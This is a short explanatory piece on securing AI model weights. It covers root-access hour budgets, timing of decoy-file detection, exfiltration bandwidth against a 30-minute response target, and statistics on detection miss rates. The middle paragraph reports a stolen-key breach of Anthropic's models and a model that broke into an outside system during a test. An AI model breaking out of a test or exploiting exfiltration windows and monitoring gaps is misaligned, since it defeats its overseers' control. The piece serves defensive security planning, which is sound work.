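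An hour of root access on ten nodes should count as ten hours. Forty administrators with standing root on all 128 training nodes would have about 3.7 million hours a month. If about one in twenty of the 19 monthly failures needs a person on a live node, one hour a month would be enough for the training nodes, so a target of 10 hours a month leaves plenty of room for serving nodes. The total hours can be calculated from the approval records.

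The clock for a decoy read has to start when the tester opens the file, because starting it at detection would leave out the time the read went unnoticed. In April 2026, contractors used a stolen key to get access to Anthropic's models, including an unreleased one. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the unreleased model had been within reach for about two weeks. Only the two-week figure shows how much time the intruders had. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticizes Anthropic for taking about three months to find out that one of its models had broken into an outside system during a test that April. The company started looking two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

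Whether the 30-minute target is fast enough depends on the outbound limit. At 100 megabits per second, 22.5 GB can leave in half an hour, less than a fifth of the most compressed copy in the table. At 1 gigabit per second, that entire copy could leave in 17 minutes, so the developer would have to lower the limit or respond faster.

One successful detection isn't enough to show that the target is realistic. If the security team catches 20 unannounced decoy reads in a row, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. After 60 in a row, that upper limit falls to about 5 percent. Five reads a month would produce 60 in a year, and some should happen outside working hours, such as at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.
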